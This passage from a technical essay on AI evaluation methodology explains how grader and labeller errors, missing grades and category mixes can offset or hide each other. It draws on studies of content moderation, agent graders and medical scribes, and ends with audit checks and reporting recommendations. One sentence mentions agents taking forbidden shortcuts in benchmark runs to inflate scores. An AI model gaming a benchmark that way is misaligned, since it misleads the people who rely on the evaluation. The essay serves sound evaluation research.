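*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the prevalence of policy violations without depending on flagged items. Prevalence is the share of all views that go to posts violating a given policy, so a violating post with 10,000 views counts 10,000 times as much as one with a single view.

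Each day, the system draws a random sample of posts, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. A post with 10,000 views and a risk score of 0.5 is 50 times as likely to be sampled as one with 1,000 views and a score of 0.1. A language model labels the sampled posts, and the estimate weights each one to offset its higher or lower chance of selection. In three policy areas, the share of violating posts in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high with risk scores as with views alone.

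Poor risk scores add little bias because they affect only which posts the language model labels. When Dobi and colleagues made the scores much less accurate in a simulation, the confidence interval became 63% wider, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate. Labelling errors are more serious because violations are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 views go to violating posts, a prevalence of 0.1%. A labeller that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content would count 90 real violations and about 100 false ones, so the measured prevalence would be 0.19%, nearly double the true rate.

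This labeller's false alarms and misses cancel at a prevalence of about 1%, according to the break-even formula given earlier. Its prevalence estimates are too high when the true rate is below that and too low when it is above.

Pinterest uses the same daily sample to report prevalence for many segments, such as countries and parts of the app. Suppose two segments have equal numbers of views and true rates of 0.1% and 1.9%. The labeller would report about 0.19% and 1.81%. These errors of about 0.09 points nearly cancel, so the overall rate would be almost exactly right at 1.0%. The reported rate would be only 5% too low for the second segment, but nearly twice the true rate for the first.

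Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the labeller's bias is nearly as large as the changes the team wants to detect. If the labeller makes more mistakes on widely seen or high-risk posts, error rates measured on a convenient test set will be wrong for correcting a view-weighted average.

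For example, suppose a tenth of posts are popular and receive 90% of views. The labeller wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless popular posts and 0.05% of other harmless posts, and it catches 90% of violations in both groups. True prevalence is 1% in each. Counting every post equally, the false-positive rate is 0.095%, but counting every view equally, it is 0.455%. These are the results of using each rate in the correction:

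| Posts | Share of views | True rate | Uncorrected | Corrected with 0.095% | Corrected with 0.455% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 90% | 1% | 1.40% | 1.45% | 1.05% |
| Other | 10% | 1% | 0.95% | 0.95% | 0.55% |
| All | 100% | 1% | 1.35% | 1.40% | 1.00% |

The error rate that counts posts equally moves the overall estimate further from the truth. The error rate that counts views equally makes the overall estimate exactly right but leaves the estimate for less popular posts at about half its true value. This correction subtracts slightly too little from popular posts and far too much from the others, and these errors cancel after weighting by views. Dobi and colleagues estimate the labeller's error rates from posts drawn with the same sampling method and weighted by views, which corrects the total. Correcting the estimate for each segment would require separate error rates.

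### Graders that flag too little or too much

*Catching One in Five* (June 2026) measures how many real problems an ordering agent's automatic checks catch. It is by Zhang, Wang and Lei, who also ran the experiment described earlier, in which they broke components of an ordering agent. The agent in this study takes orders in English and Mandarin for a coffee brand in Singapore. It searches the menu, fills a cart and must get the customer's explicit confirmation before placing an order. A model grader scores each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalization, and can add a note about a suspected bug. A separate check, called the gate, decides whether the conversation passes.

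For comparison, an analyst read the full conversations and the agent's tool calls, and recorded a problem as a *pattern* only if it recurred across conversations, kinds of scenario or languages. In the largest batch, a different reviewer examined each kind of scenario, and a verifier then tried to refute every finding. The reviewers raised 147 suspected problems, and verification confirmed 85.

The automatic checks caught 2 of the 9 patterns in one batch (22%, 95% interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate reported no failures, but human review confirmed 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues estimate the checks' overall sensitivity at roughly 18%, but they warn that this figure combines counts of different things from different batches.

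The model grader often flagged the problems that the gate missed. In 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about order confirmation or the contents of the cart. It had no suitable category for such problems, so it recorded 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate used neither the scores nor the notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule, and none of the 220 failed. The low sensitivity is therefore largely a fault in the software around the grader, which a better model would not fix.

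When a gate reports no defects, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an estimate of zero or less. But a gate that never fails a conversation for poor quality would report 0% whether 1% or 90% of conversations were defective. Zero flags would be informative if the team knew that the gate caught, say, 20% of defects. It would then flag about 6 of every 100 conversations at a true defect rate of 30%, and reporting none would be very unlikely. The team could establish that sensitivity only from independent labels, though, and human review in this batch found that the gate had caught none of 23 defects. The gate's report therefore puts no upper limit on the true rate. Its errors also can't cancel, because a gate that flags nothing has no false alarms to offset the defects it misses.

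When a gate reports some defects, its sensitivity strongly affects the estimate of the true defect rate. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reported rate of 10% could correspond to a true rate of 29% to 56%, given a sensitivity of about 20% and a specificity of 95% to 100%. They present this only as an illustration because they did not measure specificity, and their sensitivity figure counts patterns instead of individual conversations.

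The agent is in commercial use, but a program generated the test conversations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the program produced too many hard cases, such as cancellations and complicated dietary requests, where finding a defect requires comparing several messages. They expect the checks to catch a larger share of defects in ordinary traffic.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes false alarms at MagicSchool, which makes AI products for teachers and students. The company's 21 model graders, each looking for one kind of failure, raised 4,002 flags on 2,482 synthetic test cases, and only 24 of the flags were correct. The team then made the grading instructions less strict, chose a suitable model for each grader, and required several runs to agree before most graders could raise a flag. These changes reduced the number of flags to 88, of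 which 43 were correct.

The increase from 24 to 43 correct flags suggests that the original graders had missed at least 19 failures, although the team used different methods to check the two sets of flags. Nineteen misses would offset almost none of the 3,978 false alarms. The new graders' miss rate is unknown because the team checked only the flagged cases. The new graders caught all 570 failures in a separate set, but the team had designed those failures to be severe and unambiguous. Requiring several runs to agree will tend to remove uncertain cases, including some real failures.

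The direction of a grader's errors can also change suddenly. When a vendor upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's factual-accuracy grader, the reported pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and Rohlfs and colleagues traced the fall to the grader. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, Claude Opus 4.6 had a miss rate 14 percentage points higher than a single human reviewer's and a false-positive rate 2.7 points lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro's miss rate was 4 points lower than the reviewer's, and its false-positive rate was 3.3 points higher. A team that replaced Claude with Gemini could go from underestimating violations to overestimating them, even if the content stayed the same.

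### Errors that human reviewers miss

All these comparisons treat human labels as correct, but people miss errors too. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently label the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. In 7 of the 8 conversations where they disagreed, one annotator had missed a real defect. At Pinterest, the majority verdict of three human reviewers missed a smaller share of violations than a single reviewer did, by about 3 percentage points.

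Missed errors can have serious consequences in medicine, where AI scribes draft clinical notes from consultations and a clinician is expected to check and sign them. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations, which produced 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 proposed 13,678 possible errors and filtered out the less important ones. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then separately tried to refute the rest, and a third model settled disagreements. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. These errors included physical examinations recorded for telephone consultations and a prescribed dose cut in half.

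Fox and colleagues did not test whether clinicians would catch these errors before signing. They cite a preprint by the vendor of another AI scribe, in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%. This suggests clinicians miss many errors, but some of the difference could be false alarms by the automated reviewer.

Reviewers may also accept flags too readily. Fox and colleagues showed two clinicians a total of 46 possible errors, without revealing which ones the model reviewers had confirmed. The clinicians judged 45 to be genuine, including all 13 that the model reviewers had rejected. Either nearly all were real errors or the clinicians tended to agree with whatever they saw, and the test could not distinguish the two.

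Human reviewers can make offsetting errors when they accept false flags and miss real violations. In the first example, reviewers confirmed 120 flagged violations and estimated that the grader had missed another 40, for a total of 160. Suppose they wrongly accepted 20 of the flags and overlooked a third of the violations in the unflagged sample. The true figures would then be 100 and 60, which also add up to 160. The overall rate would be correct, but the grader's precision would be 50% instead of 60%, and its sensitivity 62.5% instead of 75%.

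In the scribe study, Fox and colleagues compared several review methods on 115 of the notes. The stricter model reviewer working alone and the full panel of models each flagged errors in 32 notes (27.8%), but each flagged five that the other did not. Someone comparing only the totals would miss these disagreements. Neither set of verdicts is known to be correct, so the example shows offsetting disagreements but not necessarily offsetting errors.

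The instructions made a much larger difference. When Fox and colleagues told the stricter model to apply the standard of an informal check before signing, the share of notes with errors rose to 96.5%. The effect varied by type of error. For text under the wrong heading, the share of possible errors that reviewers confirmed rose from 4.3% under the panel to 88.5%. A company that applied different review standards to different categories could therefore create differences between the categories that had little to do with its product.

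### Whether errors offset each other across categories

*Clio* (2024) describes a live system whose errors ran in opposite directions in different categories. Anthropic grouped Claude.ai conversations by topic and compared how often its safety classifiers flagged each group with how concerning a language model rated the conversations. The classifiers wrongly flagged groups of conversations about job applications, security-related programming and Dungeons & Dragons, and often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text.

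*Clio* does not report how much these errors affect the overall flag rate. Calculating this would require the size of each group and the share of its conversations that actually violated the rules. That share cannot be calculated from the ratings because they run from 1 to 5, whereas the classifiers give yes-or-no verdicts. The ratings also come from a model that may make mistakes.

The other account is a joint statement, published by Human Rights Watch (2022), on the consultancy BSR's review of how Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew content. The review found that Meta enforced its rules too strictly on Arabic content compared with Hebrew content, and too weakly on Hebrew content. BSR attributed the weak enforcement largely to the lack of a Hebrew classifier. Wrongful removals in Arabic would raise an overall removal rate and missed violations in Hebrew would lower it, but the statement gives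 no figures to show whether the two effects were similar in size.

None of these studies measures how much errors in different categories offset each other in a live system. *Clio* and the review of Meta show that errors can run in opposite directions in different categories, which is necessary for them to offset. The GitHub study estimates how much errors offset each other, but only within one kind of label, and it does not compare categories. Pinterest is probably best placed to measure offsetting across categories, because it has a random sample of all viewed content, human checks on part of that sample, and breakdowns by segment. But it keeps the absolute rates for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the net and gross errors.

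## Checks that can reveal offsetting errors

Pinterest can measure offsetting errors because it has a random sample, human labels and a breakdown by segment. Most evaluation teams start with less, but they can still look for these errors, and some checks take only a few lines of code. The table lists six checks, ordered roughly from least to most effort. The last column applies each check to the worked example, where the overall failure rate of 18% is correct but the rates computed from the log are 20% for A instead of 10%, and 15% for B instead of 30%.

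| Check | What it needs | Result in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Graded fraction by category | Counts from the log | 50% in both categories, so no warning |
| Overall score under other category mixes | Category rates and weights | Always between 15% and 20%, so no warning |
| Traits of graded and ungraded runs | Stored transcripts | Clear differences within each category, none overall |
| Changes of verdict between grader versions | Regrading of stored runs | May expose the crashes in B, but not the problem in A |
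| Net and gross error | Trusted labels | Both zero if the labels cover only graded runs |
| Random audit of ungraded runs | Reviewers' time | Shows that B fails more often than A |

### Counts and weights

Liu recommends printing the graded fraction beside every score on a leaderboard. For the agent that HAL graded in only half of its runs, the entry would have read "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%", and readers would have known not to take the 30% at face value. This check reveals runs that never reached the grader, as long as the software does not count default values as grades.

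Comparing graded fractions across categories fails to reveal the errors in the worked example, where half of the runs in each category have a grade. The graded fraction shows how many grades are missing, but not whether the ungraded runs differ from the graded ones. Unequal fractions can also be a false alarm, as when reviewers choose runs at random within each category but grade a larger share of coding runs than browsing runs.

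A count of missing grades is more useful when the log records why each grade is missing. In A, reviewers did not choose the 300 ungraded runs. In B, 90 of the 200 ungraded runs crashed the grading script, and a team that saw those crashes would know to check those 90 runs first.

Recomputing the overall score with different category weights is just as easy. In the worked example, the measured failure rate stays between 15% and 20% for any mix, because those are the measured rates for B and A. The score therefore looks stable, even though the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 30% depending on the mix.

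Changing the weights works better for detecting a sample with the wrong mix. In the earlier log where reviewers prioritized B, the team could tell from the drop from 18% to 14% that the graded runs do not represent the whole log.

If a team knows the true total for two batches with different mixes, and the category errors are the same in both, it can work out those errors without labelling any runs. It might know the totals because every failure eventually leads to a refund. In the worked example, the overall error is 0 points when A makes up 60% of the runs and −7.5 points when it makes up 30%. The only category errors that fit both results are +10 points for A and −15 points for B.

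### Differences between graded and ungraded runs

Stored transcripts allow evaluators to compare runs with and without grades on traits such as length, the number of tool calls and the way the run ended. Suppose an error message appears in 80% of failing runs and 20% of passing runs. The worked example would then give these shares of runs with an error message:

| Category | Graded runs | Ungraded runs |
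|---|---|---|
| A | 32% | 20% |
| B | 29% | 47% |
| All | 31% | 31% |

The overall comparison shows no difference because graded and ungraded runs fail equally often across the whole log. Within the categories, differences in recorded traits suggest that ungraded runs fail less often than graded ones in A and more often in B, but a trait can differ for reasons unrelated to failure. The check also misses any difference that the log does not record.

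Evaluators need to know the source of each line in the log before making this comparison. In the HAL records, the grader added its own actions to the agent's list, so graded runs would appear to contain more tool calls even if the agents had behaved identically. Liu recommends labelling every recorded action as the agent's, the simulated user's or the grader's.

Comparing passing and failing runs can then suggest whether an error raised or lowered the score. Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to count how often a suspected problem occurs in each group. If agents take forbidden shortcuts mostly in runs that fail anyway, the shortcuts have done little to inflate the score. Broken tools in failing runs, however, may have lowered it.

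They used outcomes in a similar way to find faulty tasks in TAU-bench Airline. They looked for tasks that agents almost never solved and tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones, then had language models and people examine the logs. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. But a search that starts from failures mainly finds errors that lower scores, so evaluators also have to examine suspicious passes to find errors that raise them.

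### Regrading stored runs

A second grader, or a new version of the first, can regrade stored runs without rerunning any agent. A table for each category should count changes from pass to fail separately from changes from fail to pass. When Liu regraded older airline runs, 77 verdicts changed, but many of the changes offset each other in the overall score.

The table should also count runs that previously had no grade. If the team in the worked example repaired its script so that it could read malformed output, 90 ungraded runs in B would become failures. B's measured rate would rise from 15% to 41%, or 120 failures in 290 graded runs, because 110 passing runs would still have no grade. The overall rate would rise from the correct 18% to 31% because B's error would no longer offset A's. The repair would expose the problem in B but leave A's rate unchanged, because A's ungraded runs never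 crashed the script.

Regrading can introduce new errors, as it did when Liu's telecom scores collapsed. Liu therefore recommends that the regrading software stop if too many tool results differ from those in the original run. A report should state which version of the grader produced each score and include the table of changes. The published data set should also include any corrections, since people who have already downloaded the logs may never see a notice on a website.

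Agreement between two graders is weak evidence that either is right, because they can share mistakes. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-4.1-mini check the claims in AI-written answers against medical guidelines. It rejected 235 claims that were consistent with the guidelines. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, judged the same claims using the same instructions and evidence and rejected 113 of them too, so a list of the claims on which the two models disagreed would have missed nearly half of these mistakes.

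### Net and gross error on labelled runs

With trusted labels, evaluators can calculate net and gross error directly. In the earlier example of a model grader, the reported pass rate is 8 points too low in one category and 8 points too high in another of the same size. The net error is 0 and the gross error is 8 points, so reporting both would reveal the offsetting errors.

Labelling a sample of runs can reveal offsetting errors only if the sample represents the whole evaluation. In the worked example, the errors come from runs that nobody graded. Every existing grade is correct, so labelling only the graded runs again would give a net and gross error of zero.

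Gross error also depends on how finely evaluators divide the runs. The model grader misgrades 300 of 2,000 runs (15%), wrongly passing 150 and wrongly failing 150. The category errors add up to only 8 points because some mistakes cancel within each category. Evaluators can avoid this problem by reporting the number of wrong passes and wrong failures in every category.

Small samples make gross error look larger than it is, because gross error ignores signs and so chance errors in opposite directions don't cancel. Suppose a grader misgrades 10% of runs, with equal numbers of wrong passes and wrong failures in each of 25 equally large categories. The true gross error between categories is zero. But with 40 labelled runs per category, each category's measured error will typically be off by about 5 points, and the measured gross error will average about 4 points. The measured net error will usually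 be within 2 points of zero, so a careless reader would take the results as proof of offsetting errors between categories.

One solution is to split the labels randomly into two halves and use the first half to determine whether each category's error is positive or negative. The evaluator then multiplies each category's error in the second half by +1 or −1 to match that sign, and takes the weighted sum. If the categories have no real errors, this sum averages zero. If the errors are large, the sum comes close to the true gross error.

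### A random audit of ungraded runs

The most reliable way to learn about ungraded runs is to grade a random sample of them from each category. In the worked example, the team might sample 40 from A and 40 from B. None of A's 300 ungraded runs are failures, so reviewers will find none in that sample. In B, 90 of the 200 ungraded runs are failures, so they should find about 18.

For A, the check found no failures in 40 ungraded runs, so the failure rate among all its ungraded runs is below about 9%, using a 95% interval. Ungraded runs make up half of the category, so they add at most about 4 points to the 10% from graded failures. A's overall failure rate is therefore between 10% and about 14%.

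For B, 18 of the 40 audited runs failed, or 45%, with a margin of about ±15 points. Averaging this with the 15% failure rate in the graded half gives 30% for the whole category. The margin halves to about ±8 points because the runs that already have grades add no uncertainty.

The audit settles which category is worse after reviewers have read only 80 of the 500 ungraded runs. Smaller samples would give these ranges if they contained the expected share of failures:

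| Ungraded runs reviewed per category | Failure rate in A | Failure rate in B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% to 25% | 15% to 45% |
| 20 | 10% to 18% | 19% to 41% |
| 40 | 10% to 14% | 22% to 38% |

These ranges are slightly too wide because the calculation doesn't account for reviewers sampling from a limited number of runs. The ranges overlap with 10 runs per category and only just separate with 20.

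The team has to keep the results for A and B apart. If it drew 80 runs from all 500 without regard to category, it would expect about 14 failures, or 18%. That matches the failure rate among graded runs, so the log would appear sound.

An audit of ungraded runs does not test the existing grades, so reviewers should also check some of the graded passes and failures. The audit is also weak evidence about rare events. Even if reviewers find no failures in 40 of A's 300 ungraded runs, the 300 could still contain about 26 failures, which would matter a great deal if each one caused serious harm.

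Mohl and colleagues calculate how many clean reviews would rule out a problem in 5% of transcripts with 95% confidence. If reviewers catch a share s of the problems and the true rate is r, the number needed is

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − s × r)

This gives 59 reviews for a perfect reviewer, about 75 for one who catches 80% of problems, and 119 for one who catches half. The calculation assumes that someone confirms every reported problem, so false alarms do not count. Ruling out a rate of 2.5% takes 119 reviews with a perfect reviewer and 239 with one who catches half. The study gives 99 and 199 for the 2.5% rate, but those numbers correspond to a rate of 3%.

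An evaluation with 25 categories would need 1,475 clean reviews to rule out a 5% rate in each one, even with perfect reviewers.

### What audits have found

Mohl and colleagues also audited the model graders they used to find flaws in benchmarks. For each kind of flaw, they aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark. They made 742 reviews and weighted each reviewed transcript by the number of transcripts it represented.

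For unclear answer formats, reviewers confirmed 20 problems, of which GPT-5.4 had flagged 14. Weighting lowered the estimated sensitivity from 70% to 25%, with an interval of 13% to 51%. Reviewers had seen only a small share of the unflagged transcripts, so each missed problem represented many others. For broken tools, the weighted sensitivity was 74%, with a wide interval of 42% to 100% because reviewers had confirmed only 10 problems.

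The results also imply that false alarms partly offset missed problems in the total number of flags. About 37% of GPT-5.4's flags for answer formats were correct. For every 100 real problems, it would find about 25, miss about 75 and raise about 43 false alarms. The total of 68 flags would make the grader look much better than it is. These numbers are rough because the interval for sensitivity is wide.

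Mohl and colleagues estimate that a useful measure of sensitivity requires about 100 confirmed problems. If 10% of transcripts have a problem, someone would have to read about 1,000 randomly sampled transcripts to find that many. Their reviewers could see the model graders' verdicts, which may have influenced their own judgments.

In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions, and the grader, GPT-4.1-mini, flagged 606 claims in the answers. Only 284 of those claims were real errors. To estimate how many errors the grader had missed, Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge 300 of the claims that the grader had accepted. A practising internist then reviewed all 11 claims that GPT-5.4 disputed and a random 89 of the other 289, without seeing any model's verdict.

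The internist found errors in 3 of the 11 disputed claims and 2 of the 89 others. Weighting the two groups by size gives an error rate of 3.2% among accepted claims, with an interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. The unweighted rate is 5%. Disputed claims were 12 times as likely to be wrong, but about two-thirds of the estimated errors were in claims that both models had accepted. A review of disagreements alone would have missed those errors.

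Masimov and colleagues project that the grader missed about 450 errors among 14,274 accepted claims. It raised 606 flags, but 322 of them were not real errors. The flag total is therefore only about 18% below the estimated 736 real errors, even though the grader missed roughly 60% of them. The interval for missed errors is wide, from 95 to 963, so the flag total could instead be higher than the number of real errors. The 14,274 claims are also not independent, because they come from repeated answers to the same questions. Of the 322 flags, 87 concerned claims supported by another source or another version of the guidelines, and a different standard might count those claims as errors.

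The models cost $51.82 for the whole project, including $6.34 for GPT-5.4's second judgements. These figures exclude the expert's time and the manual review of the 606 flags, which are probably the larger expense for a team doing the same.

### Objections to category scores

Scores for small categories are noisy, and comparing many categories produces false alarms. If a team tests 25 categories that contain no errors, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 72%. The team can therefore require stronger evidence in each category, such as a result that would occur by chance only 0.2% of the time. The audit in the worked example easily meets that standard. If A's ungraded runs failed 20% of the time, as its graded runs do, a sample of 40 would contain no failures in only about one in 7,500 audits. A stricter test would miss smaller errors, so a team with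 many small categories has to merge some of them or review more runs.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend hierarchical models for large samples. These models reduce noise by pulling uncertain category estimates towards the average, but they do not remove bias. In the worked example, they would move the estimates for A and B closer together, although the true rates are further apart than the estimates.

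Evaluators may not know which categories matter. A random audit helps because reviewers can sort the same runs by language, length or task type afterwards. If they try many groupings, some differences will appear by chance, so they need to confirm any pattern on new runs.

Statistical models can also suggest groupings. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, infers underlying abilities from patterns in many models' benchmark scores. Earlier methods tended to produce one dominant ability that mostly reflected model size, and Kearns's method separates size from ability. But it starts from the recorded scores, so a grading fault that affected several benchmarks could look like an ability they all measure.

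Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that category scores can mislead even when the samples are large. Groups often differ in ways that affect performance, so unequal scores do not prove that a model treats one group worse. When the data are a biased selection, the scores may also be wrong for the full population. If selection depends on both the outcome and the group, even the best possible model for the observed data can be wrong by different amounts in different groups. In the worked example, whether a grade is missing depends on both the outcome and the group.

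A weighted comparison can account for differences between groups. Suppose a system fails 50% of hard tasks and 10% of easy ones. Its failure rate will be 42% in a category where 80% of tasks are hard, but 30% in an evaluation with equal numbers of hard and easy tasks. Reweighting the whole evaluation so that hard tasks count for 80% raises its rate to 42% as well, so difficulty explains the entire gap. When Pfohl and colleagues tried this on predictions from US census data, differences in the information given to the model explained more of the gaps between ethnic groups in predictions of income than in predictions of public health insurance.

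Evaluators have to decide which characteristics to match and state the causal assumptions behind that choice. Weighting cannot correct the worked example's scores because grades are missing not at random, but a random audit can because the team chooses which runs to review. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a breakdown based only on existing grades, but it does not make the overall score any more reliable.

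Language models used to analyse logs also make mistakes, so their analysis may itself need evaluating, and reading million-token transcripts is expensive. Kirgis and colleagues reply that an imperfect signal is still useful, and that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. They also argue that reading a few logs closely is worth more than doing additional runs.

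The reply is only partly convincing. In Mohl and colleagues' audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was barely better than chance at recognizing broken tools, partly because it lacked information about how each benchmark was supposed to work. A sample that people have checked stops the regress. Kirgis and colleagues recommend balancing it between the model's positive and negative labels. A balanced sample needs weights, as the gap between 70% and 25% for answer formats shows.

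Model-assisted analysis also gives evaluators many choices about prompts, models and definitions, which can make the results hard to reproduce. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes software that stores the task context and the list of behaviours to label in a reusable file, while evaluators supply the models and analysis settings separately. The software links each label to the part of the transcript that supports it, so a reviewer can check the label quickly. Someone still has to sample the runs the model did not label as a problem.

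### What an evaluation report should state

Some errors offset each other because a score combines two kinds of failure. Anthropic advises developers to measure both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. If a report adds the two together, a rise in one can hide a fall in the other. An evaluation report should give such figures separately and state:

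- what the score measures, and how it treats timeouts, errors, refusals and unreadable grades;
- the number of runs in each category, how many have real grades, and why the others do not;
- the lowest and highest possible score for each category, given the missing grades;
- the version of the grader, with any changes of verdict since the previous version counted in each direction;
- the number of wrong passes and wrong failures that people found in each category, how they chose the runs to check, and whether they could see the grader's verdict;
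- the results of a random audit of ungraded or unflagged runs in each category, with intervals;
- the category mix behind the overall score, and the score under the mix expected in use.
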